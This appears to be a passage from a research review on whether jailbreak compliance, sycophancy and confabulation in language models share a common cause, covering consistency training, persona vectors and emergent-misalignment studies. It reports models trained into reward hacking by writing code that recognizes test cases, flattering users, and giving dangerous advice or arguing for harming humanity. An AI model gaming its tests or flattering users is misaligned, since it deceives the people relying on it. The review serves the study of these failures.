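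A simpler idea, that additions to a prompt distract the model from the request, doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work. Gautam and colleagues tested it in three models, using harmful requests that each model refused when asked plainly. Jailbreak text did draw attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. A shared weakness to distraction therefore isn't a good candidate for the common defect.

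### When consistency makes sycophancy worse

Consistency training copies whatever a model already does, including its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured whether each fault grew or shrank.

One fault was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by writing code that recognizes the test cases. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. To create sycophancy, researchers trained models on math problems in which the user's answer was always right and the assistant confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers.

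The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the two methods Irpan and colleagues used. Negative numbers mean the fault decreased.

| Fault | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation training increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. Output training did so in 13 of 20, which could easily be chance. The other five kinds of consistency training also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

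Africa and Mani explain why Irpan and colleagues found the reverse. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants, whose replies to clean prompts were mostly not sycophantic, so training the models to copy those replies helped. The models in the later study were already sycophantic, so their replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

That explanation is probably right for some of the methods, but it is harder to apply to activation and output training. In Africa and Mani's example for these two, the clean prompt is just a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds a user's wrong answer of 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so it isn't obvious how copying the reply would teach sycophancy.

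They also suggest that sycophancy persists because it is more stable than reward hacking. Agreeing with the user works in nearly any conversation and looks much the same each time, whereas reward hacking varies a lot with the task. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model replied to the same prompts, their reward-hacking replies differed about ten times as much as their sycophantic ones, as measured by a standard distance between distributions.

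This is evidence against a simple link between sycophancy and other misbehavior, but only indirect evidence about the three failures. Each model had one fault trained into it, so the experiment doesn't show two faults moving in opposite directions in the same model. The amplification also occurred mainly in base models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

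One measurement, the StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance, covered all the models. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Reward hacking usually fell, so many models must have become less prone to it while giving more harmful help. But StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers, so the near-zero scores before training may reflect poor replies rather than refusals.

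### Confabulation has no good reply to copy

Consistency training needs a prompt that the model already handles well. If the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but changes its answer when the user objects, training can teach it to keep that answer. But if it invents a club when asked plainly about a nonexistent footballer, training would teach it to repeat the invention even when the user adds something that might have made it hesitate.

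Greater consistency could even hide a model's guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person, which showed that it was guessing. A model trained to answer consistently might give the same wrong date every time.

The method could still preserve abstentions that a model already makes. Suppose a model abstains when asked about an obscure footballer, but makes up a career when the user adds, "I know you know this one." Researchers could pair the two prompts and train the model to abstain on both. They could then test whether it also became harder to jailbreak, as it should if abstention and refusal share a signal. No published study seems to have tried this.

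The existing tests of factual accuracy are poor substitutes for a test of confabulation. Irpan and colleagues found that output training raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 76.9% to 78.7%, but such questions don't let a model abstain. Africa and Mani included TruthfulQA among their general tests, but it doesn't measure confabulation either.

Pandey's training against sycophancy doesn't fill the gap, because Pandey didn't test whether the models made up fewer facts.

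### Does training in one failure cause the others?

Researchers can also test for a common cause by training one failure into a model and checking whether the others increase. If over-compliance is a single tendency, training a model to be sycophantic should make it confabulate more and refuse fewer harmful requests.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a way to track such changes, using directions they call persona vectors. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show each trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it. The resulting vectors predicted how further training would change the model's behavior, and adding or subtracting them changed that behavior directly. Training a model to show one trait often strengthened the others too.

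This may be weaker evidence for a common defect than it seems, because training that moves the activations along one vector also moves them along any vector that overlaps with it. The overlap might represent something as broad as "a bad reply", which would link almost any two faults.

The vectors for hallucination may also miss ordinary confabulation, because following an instruction to make things up is different from making things up when the model doesn't know the answer. Evil is also hard to explain as over-compliance, since a model that insults a user or wishes people harm isn't trying to please anyone. If evil rises together with the other two traits, the common factor is probably broader than a readiness to comply.

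Studies that measured jailbreaks found that the results depend on which fault a model is trained to have. Tang and colleagues' Llama model fulfilled 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucinated replies, but only 8% after training on sycophantic ones. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models to be more sycophantic raised their scores for other kinds of misbehavior by less than five points. The tests included TruthfulQA and StrongREJECT, so the training seems to have increased false answers and harmful compliance only slightly.

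The distinction is even sharper in work on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued for harming humanity. Compared with models trained to comply with harmful requests, the insecure-code models misbehaved more on ordinary questions but were more likely to refuse a harmful request. Training can therefore make a model broadly harmful or compliant with harmful requests without doing much to produce the other failure.

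This is hard to reconcile with a single scale from good behavior to bad. It is less of a problem for the over-compliance explanation, which predicts a link among compliance, sycophancy and confabulation but not with malice. The comparison would be more useful if it showed whether the models trained to comply with harmful requests also invented more facts and gave in to users more often.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently when the researchers repeated the training. Models usually learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, and stopping the training early could prevent the wider misbehavior. So whether training in one failure leads to another may depend partly on the amount of training.

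Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a common defect. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the trained model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no general direction for misalignment that carried over between trained models, and they argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

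If that is right, training a model to hallucinate might make it more sycophantic only because tests of both failures use similar factual questions. Researchers could check this by measuring sycophancy and unrelated faults on prompts that are equally distant from the training data. If sycophancy still rose more, prompt similarity couldn't explain the whole effect.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide a much better test of how harm spreads. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured changes in eight kinds of misbehavior, including hallucination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They removed test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a model on the same prompts with good replies, and these control models showed almost no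 increase in misbehavior.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. This counts against the idea that bad training worsens a single general fault, although some of the eight behaviors could still tend to become more common together.

The scoring used by Domingues and colleagues could make hallucination and harmful compliance look more separate than they are. They count a refusal as a safe reply to a dangerous request, but exclude refusals when they calculate the hallucination rate. If a model started declining more prompts at random, its rate of dangerous replies would fall while its hallucination rate stayed the same. They report refusals separately, so readers can check whether a difference between the two rates comes from declining more often.
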